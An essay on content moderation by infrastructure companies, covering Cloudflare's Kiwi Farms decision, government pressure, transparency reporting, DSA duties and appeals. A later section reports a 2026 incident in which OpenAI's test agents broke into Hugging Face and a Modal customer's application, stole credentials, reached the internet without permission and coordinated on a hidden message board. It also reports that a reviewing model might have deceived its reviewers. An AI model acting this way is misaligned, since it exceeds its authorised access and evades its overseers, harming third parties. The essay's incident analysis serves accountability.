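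Goodman cites research by Katie Stoughton and Paul Rosenzweig, who found that hardly any infrastructure providers disclosed their moderation decisions beyond the occasional announcement. The well-known cases make the industry look more open than it is. In 2018 Cloudflare refused to serve Switter, a social network for sex workers, because of a new American anti-trafficking law. EFF noted that the press and Cloudflare itself gave this decision far less attention than the one on Kiwi Farms.

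Secrecy is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because no technical barrier stops a company from explaining why it switched off a server. Goodman proposes compulsory public reporting, though this may not help much if nobody reads the reports.

Neutral companies can also hide information from the public. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* cites Alex Stamos's observation that Cloudflare's service concealed which company was hosting Kiwi Farms, so campaigners couldn't put pressure on the host. Cloudflare wanted complaints to go to the company closest to the content, but its own service made that company harder to find.

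### Pressure from governments

The claim that interventions invite government pressure rests mainly on Cloudflare's account. The company stopped protecting the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in 2017 and 8chan in 2019. Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that after both decisions the company saw "a dramatic increase in authoritarian regimes" asking it to drop human rights organisations. The officials often quoted Cloudflare's own explanations back to it.

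Cloudflare gives no figures and names no governments, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was or whether it would have happened anyway. The company also has an interest in concluding that it must stay neutral, because that gives it an answer to everyone who asks it to drop a customer. Still, its report that officials quoted its words suggests that the earlier decisions had at least given them an argument.

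Politicians and governments don't need a precedent to put pressure on a company, though. Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon in 2010, years before the terminations that Cloudflare regrets. In Vietnam, state-owned telecoms companies took servers used by Facebook offline until Facebook agreed to censor much more "anti-state" material. But once a company has intervened voluntarily, it can no longer reply that it never does. Prince and Starzak thought that each voluntary termination weakened Cloudflare's case in the same way when it resisted court orders to block sites through its DNS services.

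Balkin describes how a government that wants to silence a speaker can instead put pressure on the companies that carry the speech. To protect itself, a company may then remove more of other people's speech than the law requires, which is known as collateral censorship. The company has little reason to fight for a customer who pays it almost nothing, and the government avoids having to defend its demand in court.

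American law puts some limits on how officials can press companies to drop a customer. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressuring banks and insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In May 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not punish or suppress the group's speech by threatening those companies with government action.

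The ruling applies well to infrastructure companies because Vullo allegedly put pressure on the NRA's suppliers, not the NRA itself. A regulator who threatened a cloud host over a customer's politics would be doing much the same thing. But the customer has to prove it, and *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard that can be. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, were likely to cause any future restriction of their posts. The majority therefore did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

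WikiLeaks would probably have had the same difficulty. Lieberman could call publicly for companies to drop it, but unlike Vullo he could not fine them himself, and Amazon said it had acted on its own terms of service. The more reasons a provider's terms give it for dropping a customer, the harder it is for that customer to show that an official's phone call made the difference. If the provider is normally neutral, a sudden change in its behaviour is better evidence of pressure. This seems to me the best argument for neutrality in American law, though it doesn't help a customer whose provider is under pressure from a government that the First Amendment doesn't bind.

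### Regulation instead of prohibition

Goodman accepts that all three premises describe infrastructure moderation as it is now, but argues that they are reasons to regulate it rather than ban it. He favours rules on proportionality, public reporting and fair hearings, with neutrality kept as the general rule. According to Goodman, Busch also favours a regulatory framework and would base it on the Santa Clara Principles, standards that academics and campaigners wrote mainly for platforms.

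Konstantinos Komaitis, formerly a senior director at the Internet Society, reached a similar position more reluctantly. In October 2021 he wrote in Techdirt that infrastructure companies should remain neutral by default and intervene only in exceptional cases, within a predictable legal framework. A year later, after the Kiwi Farms case, he still considered infrastructure moderation dangerous, but wrote in Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation* that in such cases "inaction feels like aiding and abetting". He proposed an outside panel to scrutinise providers' decisions.

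Goodman's reply answers some objections better than others. Regulation can make companies publish what they do and try narrower measures first, although a registrar would still have no way to delete a single sentence from a website. Regulation is weakest against government pressure because it depends on the government being willing to restrain itself. Goodman expects procedural safeguards to limit informal pressure, and they might in a country with independent courts, but an authoritarian government could follow the procedures and still pressure companies.

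Goodman wants neutrality with exceptions, and the companies and campaigners who defend neutrality mostly allow exceptions too. Cloudflare's policy in August 2022 was to keep protecting sites it found repugnant, but it still terminated security services for child sexual abuse material and for organisations under sanctions. EFF advised companies that couldn't answer the hard questions consistently to concentrate on providing reliable services, which leaves some room for companies that can answer them to intervene. The two camps disagree about whether a provider may ever act on its own judgement about lawful or disputed material before a court or legislature has told it to.

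### Threats to life

Emergencies are the hardest case for people who want to wait for the courts. In its first post on Kiwi Farms, EFF asked whether emergencies should be an exception but did not answer. The domain companies had already made an exception for threats to human life in their 2020 framework, which also covers human trafficking and the illegal sale of opioids.

Those are terrible crimes, but they are not all emergencies. A site may have been selling opioids for months, and a registrar could often ask a court about it with little changing while it waited. The framework's exception depends mainly on how serious the harm is. To justify acting before a court rules, a company also needs to show that waiting would make the harm worse.

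Cloudflare cited an emergency when it blocked Kiwi Farms, three days after publishing its policy of protecting even repugnant sites. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that specific threats had escalated over 48 hours and that the police were moving too slowly to keep up with the danger. He said providers had no way to work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency, so Cloudflare was deciding alone.

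Cloudflare had contacted police in several jurisdictions over the previous two weeks, so the authorities knew about the threats. Prince doesn't mention any of them declaring an emergency or asking for the block. He also denied that the public campaign against Kiwi Farms was the direct reason for it. That may be true, but the campaign was aimed at Cloudflare and the threats had escalated along with it, so even a sincere executive would find it hard to tell whether he was responding to the danger or the pressure. Prince admitted that the block might make the site's users more dangerous by leaving them isolated and angry.

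If the provider decides when the exception applies, it will stay neutral only until it is alarmed enough to act, but leaving the decision to a court may make the exception useless in the emergencies it is meant to cover. Precise wording can only slightly reduce this problem. Prince was right that a faster route to a public authority was needed, but Cloudflare had the resources to press for one before September 2022, and it had already faced this kind of decision twice.

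### From websites to running AI systems

Balkin, Thompson, EFF and Goodman were writing about websites between 2018 and 2024, and much of their debate depends on the value of speech. When a journalist asked how Cloudflare made sure it wasn't supporting terrorism, Cloudflare (2013) replied, "A website is speech. It is not a bomb." It added that a website creates no imminent danger. The company's later decision on Kiwi Farms is hard to reconcile with that position, but the distinction is useful for thinking about AI, because some AI systems are considerably more like a bomb than a website is.

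When an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, it does the damage itself and suspending its account interrupts it, whereas a threatening post does its worst damage when somebody reads it and acts on it. The provider also needs less context to recognize the break-ins, because it can count attempted logins, while judging a post can mean deciding whether a joke was really a threat.

Supporters of neutrality have long accepted this kind of intervention. The domain companies' framework covers malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. ICANN's *Advisory* explains similar duties in the contracts that registrars and registries have with ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Cloudflare's hosting policy lets it remove active malware and the systems that control it. An agent that is attacking other computers belongs in the same category, and a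 host can suspend it without taking a position on anyone's opinions.

The case for neutrality is much stronger for a published model file than for an attacking agent, because removing the file restricts what people can share and learn. People publish weights partly so that others can study, criticise and improve them, and most of those who download a model may have lawful plans for it. If one of them later uses it for an attack, a human choice comes between the publication and the harm, as it does with a manual or an inflammatory pamphlet. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read a pamphlet, and a manual can't carry out its own instructions.

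The case for urgency is also weaker, because removing a file doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded or stop a copy that is already running. Speed might matter in the first hour after publication, or if a runaway system were downloading the file to install itself on more machines. In the second case, the file would be part of an attack in progress, and blocking that download would be a narrower response than removing the model for everyone.

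This comparison also separates two concerns that usually go together in arguments about websites, restricting speech and disrupting unrelated services. A company that hosts model files can remove one file and leave the others alone, but what it removes is close to speech. A compute provider that suspends an account may stop an activity nobody would call speech, and take down the customer's payroll and booking systems with it. Both companies should therefore try the narrower measures Goodman recommends, the host to protect people's freedom to publish and the compute provider to protect those who depend on the customer's other services.

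Many running systems fall between these examples. A chatbot that millions of people use to write, translate and look things up carries a great deal of speech, even if it has also started giving some users dangerous instructions. An agent that floods a social network with political messages is both acting and speaking. A provider would do better to consider what the system is doing at that moment than whether it counts as AI. It should respond quickly to attempts to break into computers, but usually leave objectionable answers to the AI developer, much as Goodman leaves individual posts to the platform.

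Infrastructure companies would face almost the same government pressure over AI. McSherry suggests that before a company moderates anything, it should ask whether governments will try to hijack the process. A government that wanted to silence a dissident group's chatbot could describe it as out of control, just as officials borrowed Cloudflare's language about the Daily Stormer. The provider would then need evidence of an attack that it could check for itself, because it could not rely on the government's claim of an emergency.

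*NRA v. Vullo* would offer the group some protection if American officials threatened its host because of what the chatbot said. It would probably do much less for a company if an official wanted its agent stopped for breaking into computers, because the ruling concerns the suppression of speech. This weaker protection is reasonable if the agent is breaking in. But if the official is wrong, the company may have lost its service because of an informal phone call, with no order to appeal and a weak free speech claim.

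## Transparency reports from infrastructure companies

If an official phones a host and persuades it to drop a customer, the public may never learn about the call. Goodman wants compulsory reporting to address this secrecy. A transparency report is a regular public account of how often, why and at whose request a company restricted customers or disclosed their data. But companies use the name for several kinds of documents, and some don't cover customers losing their service.

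Many companies count only demands from governments and courts. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* on legal requests for information, for example, covers what governments and private parties have asked it to disclose about its customers. Some companies also count their own restrictions, such as removing files or closing accounts, whether or not anyone ordered them to. An incident report describes one event in detail, usually after something has gone badly wrong. To judge whether a host acted fairly in an emergency, an outsider needs both an incident report and the host's figures on restrictions, which show how unusual the decision was.

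Companies write transparency reports from their own records, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the totals are complete. The totals also don't show whether any one decision was right. Still, when a company publishes a figure, it makes a claim that a court or a former employee could later contradict. The web page for Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* lists six things the company said it had never done as of 14 July 2026, such as giving anyone its encryption keys or changing a customer's content at the request of the police. If an item disappeared, readers would have good reason to ask why, but they can't check the items that remain.

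### Who was reporting in 2022

Stoughton and Rosenzweig (2022), in *Toward Greater Content Moderation Transparency Reporting*, looked for transparency reports from 116 companies other than social media platforms. They concentrated on larger companies, which they expected to report more. Even so, 60 of the companies had never published a transparency report. Of the 56 that had, 37 covered only legal demands, nine described their policies or commitment to free expression without giving data on their own content decisions, and the remaining ten gave such data.

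At most seven of the ten companies that reported on their own decisions were infrastructure providers, because Discord, Snapchat and LINE are messaging services and so belong to the application layer. Those three and Mega were the only companies that gave a detailed breakdown of what they had moderated and what happened to the offenders.

The number of companies publishing a transparency report peaked at 44 in 2020 and fell to 41 in 2021. Some of those that stopped also deleted their old reports. Others kept theirs so deep in their websites that a search for "Transparency Report" didn't find them.

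Stoughton and Rosenzweig attribute the silence to choice, since every company they examined had reserved the right in its terms to moderate content. But a company can reserve that right and rarely use it, so some of the silent companies may have had very little to report. Without reports, nobody can tell which ones. Still, the incentives favour silence. Keeping records costs money, and, as *Facts and Where to Find Them* points out about platforms, opponents can use any disclosure against the company in court or in the press, especially one that admits a mistake.

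### What Cloudflare counts

Cloudflare now publishes much more than most companies did in 2022. As of mid-July 2026, its latest available *Transparency Report* on abuse covered the second half of 2025. The table shows the complaints Cloudflare received about material stored on its own servers, where it can remove individual files.

| Subject of complaint | Reports received | Reports acted on | Counter-notices and appeals |
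|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 258,592 | 177,864 | 840 |
| Copyright | 121,681 | 67,941 | 0 |
| Trademark | 23,280 | 3,969 | 2 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | 195 | 74 | 0 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 182 | 77 | 0 |
| Threats | 176 | 7 | 0 |

Threats are the closest of these categories to an emergency, and Cloudflare acted on 4% of the reports about them, compared with 56% of the copyright reports. It says it often takes no action because a report is incomplete or invalid, or because someone has already dealt with the material. But it doesn't give separate figures for each reason, so a reader can't tell whether most of the other 169 reports of threats had no merit or Cloudflare's standard for acting was too strict. "Acted on" also includes cases in which the customer removed the material, so the column doesn't show how often Cloudflare overrode a customer.

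Cloudflare handled most phishing and copyright reports automatically, with a median time of less than an hour. For the rest, the median was 154 hours, or more than six days, including the time it gives customers to respond. That figure combines all types of abuse, so readers can't tell how quickly Cloudflare responds to a death threat.

The figures in a transparency report depend on how the company categorises its actions. Cloudflare reports zero "voluntary terminations" in each half of 2025. It uses the term for a few well-publicised cases in which it cut off sites whose users were intentionally harming others, presumably cases like Kiwi Farms. In a note under a different table, it discloses that its automated systems ended the storage service of 59,843 accounts that it had linked to copyright abuse. It also ended services to 487 accounts over child sexual abuse material. Cloudflare counts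 both groups under other headings, so anyone who read only the "voluntary" row would badly underestimate how often the company cuts customers off.

The small number of appeals is hard to interpret too. Customers made 840 appeals over phishing, while Cloudflare acted on phishing more than 400,000 times, including cases it found itself. Perhaps Cloudflare was nearly always right, or perhaps criminals don't bother to appeal and honest customers don't know how. The number of successful appeals would help settle this, but the table doesn't include it. Meta publishes such figures. According to Goodman, Meta reversed about 198,000 decisions on hate speech after appeals in the last quarter of 2022.

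When another company hosts a site, Cloudflare usually can't remove the content, so it puts a warning page in front of phishing and malware. It took 427,125 such actions against technical abuse in the half-year, plus 3,310 involving domains registered through its own registrar. It suspends those domains only if it can't show a warning page, which is sensible because suspension takes the whole domain offline. But Cloudflare counts warnings and suspensions together in the 3,310, so the figure doesn't show how many domains it suspended.

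### Orders, and requests that are not orders

Cloudflare's report lists governments and courts in separate tables. The company received four government orders about material it hosted and 15 orders to block sites hosted elsewhere. In response to the blocking orders, it geoblocked 2,791 domains, making each unavailable in one country. The number of orders is a poor guide to their effect, because France accounts for only one order but 1,238 domains, though some of those domains may belong to orders that Cloudflare counted in the previous half-year.

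When Cloudflare geoblocks a site, it shows visitors a page with a link to the order requiring the block. This is better evidence than any total in a transparency report, because readers can check who issued the order and what it covers, and lawyers can challenge it.

An informal request leaves no such record. Cloudflare's tables on governments count orders and have no obvious place for a call like the one Amazon received from Lieberman's staff. If the company then dropped the customer under its own terms, the case would appear, if at all, among the company's own restrictions. A report can therefore be accurate about every government order and still omit government pressure. The simplest remedy would be an extra row for restrictions that followed contact with an official, whatever the company believes its reason was.

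The reports also come out too late to help during an emergency. Cloudflare's report for the second half of 2025 has a revision date of 26 February 2026, almost eight months after the start of the period it covers.

### The European duty to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this reporting compulsory. Article 15 requires companies that carry or store other people's information to report on their content moderation at least once a year. They must report the number of orders they receive from EU governments and the number of restrictions they impose on their own initiative, sorted by type of violation and restriction. Hosts must also report how many complaints they receive about illegal material and the median time they take to act. Small companies are exempt unless they run one of the very large platforms.

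The law covers mere conduits (services that only pass information along), caching services such as CDNs, and hosting services such as cloud companies. Mere conduits include ISPs and, according to the law's preamble, domain registries and registrars. Tech Policy Press' *Knocking at the Door of Transparency* calls the duty to publish transparency reports the most important new obligation on conduits and caching services. Without this duty, a conduit would have little reason to explain what it does, because users' complaints create almost no liability for it.

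The duty appears to have had some effect. Cloudflare said it had revamped its 2024 reports to reflect the DSA, adding response times and more detail on hosted material. The company had already been publishing reports for more than a decade, so its case doesn't show how the law has affected companies that used to publish nothing. A new count of Stoughton and Rosenzweig's 116 companies would be more informative.

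The European Commission has also written standard templates, because reports are almost impossible to compare when each company chooses its own categories. Companies had to start collecting data in this format in July 2025 and publish the first reports using it in 2026. The templates will help, but companies still have to decide what to count in each category. Cloudflare's trademark complaints rose from 4,861 in the first half of 2025 to 23,280 in the second, but it recorded many of them as phishing after acting on them. Another company with the same complaints could report a sharp rise in trademark abuse.

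Article 15 fits an AI emergency less well. The DSA defines content moderation as action against illegal content or information that breaks the company's terms, including suspending the account of whoever provided it. If a compute provider suspended an agent for breaking into other companies' computers, it could argue that it had stopped conduct rather than moderated information, and leave the case out of its report. Even if it included the suspension, it would only have to count it in an annual total, because Article 15 doesn't require companies to describe individual decisions.

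Goodman would like other countries to copy the duty, for example by extending the transparency rules in Britain's Online Safety Act from platforms to infrastructure providers. He also notes that the DSA gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms but not from infrastructure companies. Lawmakers reasoned that very large platforms have more influence over what people see. That is true of most individual decisions, but a host can take a whole platform offline with one decision. Goodman would start with compulsory reports and use them to find out whether researchers need more. That order is reasonable for routine decisions, although readers can't learn much about a rare emergency from a bare count.

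### Who disclosed what about Hugging Face

The intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, shows what incident reports can add. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

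After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared this evidence privately and on 20 July established the connection, which neither could easily have worked out alone. OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

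OpenAI disclosed the other companies involved more slowly. Quartz reported that in an update to its first statement, OpenAI said its agents had accessed four accounts on four services but did not name the services. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that one was Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. OpenAI confirmed Modal's name in its technical report of 26 August but referred to another affected company only as "Organization 1". It had found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the misuse of one customer's account. That is a fair reason not to name the company, but it leaves the company's other customers unaware that they might have questions to ask.

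Modal came closest in this incident to being a compute provider facing an AI emergency, since an agent took over a customer's application on its machines and used it to attack someone else. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's account supports this, because the agent broke into the customer's application, not Modal's own systems. But the quoted statement covers only whether the attack spread beyond one customer. If Modal were acting as an emergency regulator, the public would also want to know when Modal noticed the agent and whether it could have stopped it.

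OpenAI's report contains some facts that reflect badly on the company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out that a month earlier, another team had seen agents using such a board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI accepted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have left this out, though OpenAI knew that investigators might find it. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that same week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

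Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions it had given the agents, any code, and the messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face had published a slightly shorter account on 29 July that included lines of code and evidence from its systems. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had more systems to describe and more secrets in them. But without code and logs to test claims against, other engineers have to take most of a prose account on trust.

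### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

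OpenAI set the limits of the review. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the reviewers read came from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood member's own summary, gives the period OpenAI defined as 7 to 13 July. Either way, the review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The reviewers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company investigated it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

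Within those limits, METR had good access. OpenAI first planned a two-day review and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. It also provided more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it, so METR had to ask for data instead of collecting it directly.

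OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. Citing intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is valuable because it helps readers judge the redactions by giving them the view of someone who has seen the removed material.

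Better access would not have fixed two weaknesses in the review. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught some mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. It also admitted that, while negotiating the text, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future. METR stands by its findings, but any reviewer who needs an invitation will have the same worry.

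METR wants more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents and wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, with legal force if companies refuse. That suits serious incidents, where the question is often what the company should have noticed, but it would be excessive every time a host suspends an account for an hour.

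### A report on an emergency suspension

None of these documents is quite what the public would need after a host shut down an AI system. The Carnegie Endowment's *Operational Reporting By Online Services* (2023) drew on 98 earlier proposals to suggest eight categories of reporting, including enforcement of a service's policies and requests from outsiders. Reports in these categories would help researchers understand how a service normally works, but a report on an emergency suspension has the narrower purpose of letting someone uninvolved reconstruct one decision.

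In the earlier example, Host B suspended the delivery company's agent under a published rule. Its report could look like this.

| Field | What the host would report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule on attacks against outside systems, and the 15 minutes in which the operator did not reply | Same day |
| Evidence | How many outside machines the agent tried to enter, and how the host knew | Summary the same day, technical detail later |
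| Who asked | Nobody, or the name of any official, company or customer who contacted the host about the agent | Same day, with rare exceptions |
| Duration | When the suspension began and ended, and who extended it | Start time the same day, then updates |
| Bystanders affected | The pharmacies and patients whose deliveries were late, and any other services that stopped | Estimate within a week, then corrections |
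| Outcome of review | Who examined the decision, what they concluded and what the host changed | When the review ends |

The field on bystanders is the hardest to complete because, as Goodman points out, infrastructure providers can't automatically see how many people use what they carry. A host knows that it stopped a server but not that a pharmacy was relying on it, so it would have to ask the customer, who may exaggerate. A rough estimate with a stated source is still better than none, because without one the host would judge its decision only by the attack it stopped.

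The entry on who asked should include informal contacts, even if the host says they made no difference. The host should also report emergencies in which it considered a suspension and decided against it. It could leave out the customer's name in those cases, since an unfounded accusation might do more damage than the suspension would have.

Companies have good security reasons to delay publishing some of the evidence. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that other companies also use to store software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and worked with it on repairs. Publishing the details immediately would have given attackers a method before anyone could block it. The same applies to stolen passwords that still work and to the exact signals a host uses to detect a runaway agent. A host may also need to withhold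 who contacted it if the police are about to arrest the operator.

These reasons for withholding details expire at different times. A flaw is safe to describe once customers have had a chance to install the fix, and a stolen password once its owner has changed it, but a detection method may stay sensitive for years. The host should mark each missing entry as withheld, give the reason and set a date for reconsidering it. An outside reviewer could read the full version and state whether the public one omits anything important, as METR did. The reviewer should also check that entries are being withheld for security, since the limit on quotations in METR's report protected OpenAI's intellectual property.

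If the agent might move to other providers' machines, those providers need the technical evidence within minutes and can't wait for publication. The host can send it to them privately. The start time and the trigger seldom reveal anything useful to an attacker, who will already have noticed that the agent has stopped.

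## Notice, appeals and due process when action cannot wait

To get back online, a suspended customer has to reach someone who can reverse the decision; publishing a report about the suspension does not restore service. Due process means that whoever takes something important from a person should give notice and reasons, and let the person answer in front of an impartial decision-maker. The hearing normally comes before the action, but in an emergency a company may have to suspend the customer first and rely on post-decision review, which is a hearing or appeal held after the suspension takes effect.

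### What courts expect from governments

The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take anyone's "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. The guarantee doesn't normally apply to companies, which have rights of their own and, unlike governments, can't fine or imprison people who never agreed to deal with them. Their customers can also, in principle, go elsewhere. Courts make exceptions, for example when a company does a job that traditionally only governments have done, or when the government coerces its decision. But in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private operator of public access television channels, because governments have never been the only ones to host other people's speech. A cloud host sued for denying a customer due process would probably win on the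 same reasoning.

So the delivery company in the earlier example could claim due process against the public agency that ordered Host C to suspend the company's agent. If Host A or Host B suspended the same agent for the same reasons, the company could rely only on its contract.

The constitutional cases are still a useful yardstick, because American courts have spent more than a century deciding when a hearing can wait. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy food it believed had gone bad before holding any hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplied the general test. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a full oral hearing, and the Court weighed three factors:

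1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought doctors' written reports made mistakes fairly unlikely, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, were not limited to people in financial need. He would also receive back pay if he later won the full hearing. But the Court considered the length of a wrongful cut-off important, and a final decision could take more than a year.

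For a host, the first factor varies enormously. A customer might lose a test server for a day, which is an annoyance, or every server for a week, which could put a small company out of business. The second factor depends on the evidence. A log of attempted break-ins leaves less room for error than a manager's impression that a system is behaving strangely, although the log can't show whether the attempts were part of an authorised security test.

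The third factor needs the most care because a company is not a government. The balance should include the public's interest in stopping an attack and the cost of holding hearings, but not the host's interest in avoiding bad publicity.

A host's mistakes are also harder to excuse because Eldridge would have got his money back if he had won. A customer that wins an appeal gets its servers back but has still lost days of service, and cloud contracts usually limit the damages it can recover.

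### A hearing first, if there is time

Goodman would start from the Manila Principles, which civil society organisations drew up in 2015. He prefers them to the Santa Clara Principles because they cover infrastructure companies as well as platforms. As Goodman explains Principle V(a), a provider must hear the user before it acts, unless this is impossible or impractical. In that case it must notify the user and review its decision as soon as possible. He thinks a later appeal may not be enough, because infrastructure companies' decisions usually do more damage than those of platforms and are prone to miscalculation.

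This is the right order, but "impractical" could excuse almost anything, because hearings are always inconvenient for the company holding them. As with acting before a court rules, the exception should apply only if waiting would make the harm worse. "As soon as possible" is just as vague, because a company with one overworked reviewer could take a month and still claim to have met that standard.

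A prior hearing can be as short as a phone call. In the version of the delivery company example where the break-ins were an authorised test, a five-minute call would have prevented the mistake, but nobody answered, and a host can't wait indefinitely for a customer who has gone home. Cloudflare's *Abuse report obligations* tells customers to reply to abuse notices within 24 hours or risk suspension, and advises them to use a mailing list that reaches several people. If an AI agent is attacking other computers, the customer would need a contact who can answer within minutes. The notice should also go through a channel that the agent doesn't control, because the company may well have put the same agent in charge of its email.

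Sometimes a warning would be self-defeating, because an operator who intends the harm could use the extra time to copy the system elsewhere. This risk can justify withholding notice until the suspension takes effect, but rarely afterwards. Public Interest Registry's *PIR Anti-Abuse Principles* allow for notice after the fact in some cases.

### The gap in the Digital Services Act

European law gives customers some of this protection. Article 17 of the DSA requires hosts, including cloud companies, to send a statement of reasons to a customer whose content they remove or whose service they suspend. The statement must state the facts the host relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether it used automated tools, how long the restriction will last, if relevant, and how to challenge it. The host must send it no later than the day the restriction takes effect. Article 17 doesn't cover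 ISPs, registrars or CDNs when they only pass on or temporarily store information.

An explanation for a suspension is of limited use if the user can only challenge it in court. Article 20 of the DSA therefore requires online platforms to run a free internal complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision, and forbids them from deciding complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform has to pay the fees if it loses. Neither article applies to a cloud host that only supplies the infrastructure for someone else's website or app, because the DSA defines an online platform as a host that also distributes its users' material to the public.

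| What the company must provide | ISPs, registrars and CDNs | Cloud hosts and compute providers | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal complaints system (Article 20) | No | No | Yes, unless small |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | No | Yes, unless small |

Oddly, this means that somebody whose holiday video is removed by YouTube can complain to YouTube and then to an outside body, while an entire social network suspended by its cloud host has a right to an explanation but otherwise has to rely on its contract and the courts. A site that publishes AI models for anyone to download probably counts as an online platform, so a developer who lost one model file there could have more rights of appeal than a developer whose compute provider stopped all their work.

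Lawmakers may have assumed that a host's customers are businesses that can look after themselves, but small companies often can't. It is also unclear under Article 17, as under Article 15, whether stopping an agent's attack counts as restricting information.

Goodman questions how realistic or proportionate Article 21 is even for platforms, and notes that users have already won cases against platforms in national courts. In emergencies, extending Article 20 to hosts would help more than extending Article 21, because the outside bodies that decide Article 21 disputes have 90 days, or up to 180 for complex ones. Article 20 requires only that complaints be handled in a timely way, but a host could do that overnight.

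### The appeals that exist now

Some infrastructure companies offer appeals though no law requires them to. The best-developed example is at Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that runs the .org domain. *A Responsible Domain Industry Needs a Responsible Registrant Appeals Process*, which Cimbolic wrote as PIR's general counsel, describes the two steps. The owner of a suspended domain first asks PIR to reconsider, at no charge. If PIR refuses, the owner can appeal to Forum, an outside arbitration company. Forum charges $1,200, of which PIR pays $700 and the owner pays $500. The owner gets the $500 back if the appeal succeeds.

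PIR consulted human rights groups and others on the design. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Public Interest Registry implements I&JPN recommendation with new Appeals Process* (2020) described the process as consistent with the network's advice to registries. PIR still offered its *Anti-Abuse Policy Appeals Process* in 2026. The free first step is sensible, because most mistakes are probably simple ones that a second look will catch. The $500 fee is harder to defend. It discourages frivolous appeals, but it is many times the yearly price of a domain, and a small charity may prefer to buy a new name.

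Cimbolic wrote that Public Interest Registry (PIR) had already reversed "several suspensions" at the informal step, some because criminals had taken over the domain without its owner's knowledge. Domain Name Wire reported that PIR had suspended about 6,500 domains in the previous year and had turned down some appeals. PIR's *ORG Anti-Abuse Metrics* gives current totals for suspensions but none for appeals, so the share of appeals that succeed is unknown.

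Like the owners of the hijacked domains, customers whose accounts are used in AI attacks will often be victims themselves. When OpenAI's agent took over a customer's application on Modal, the attack was real but the customer was innocent. A reviewer who asks only whether the host was right to act would uphold a suspension in such a case and leave the customer offline. PIR thinks a registry shouldn't suspend a hijacked domain, and that the registrar or host should help the owner regain control. A compute provider may have to stop the attack first, but its reviewer should then ask how soon it can return the account to its owner.

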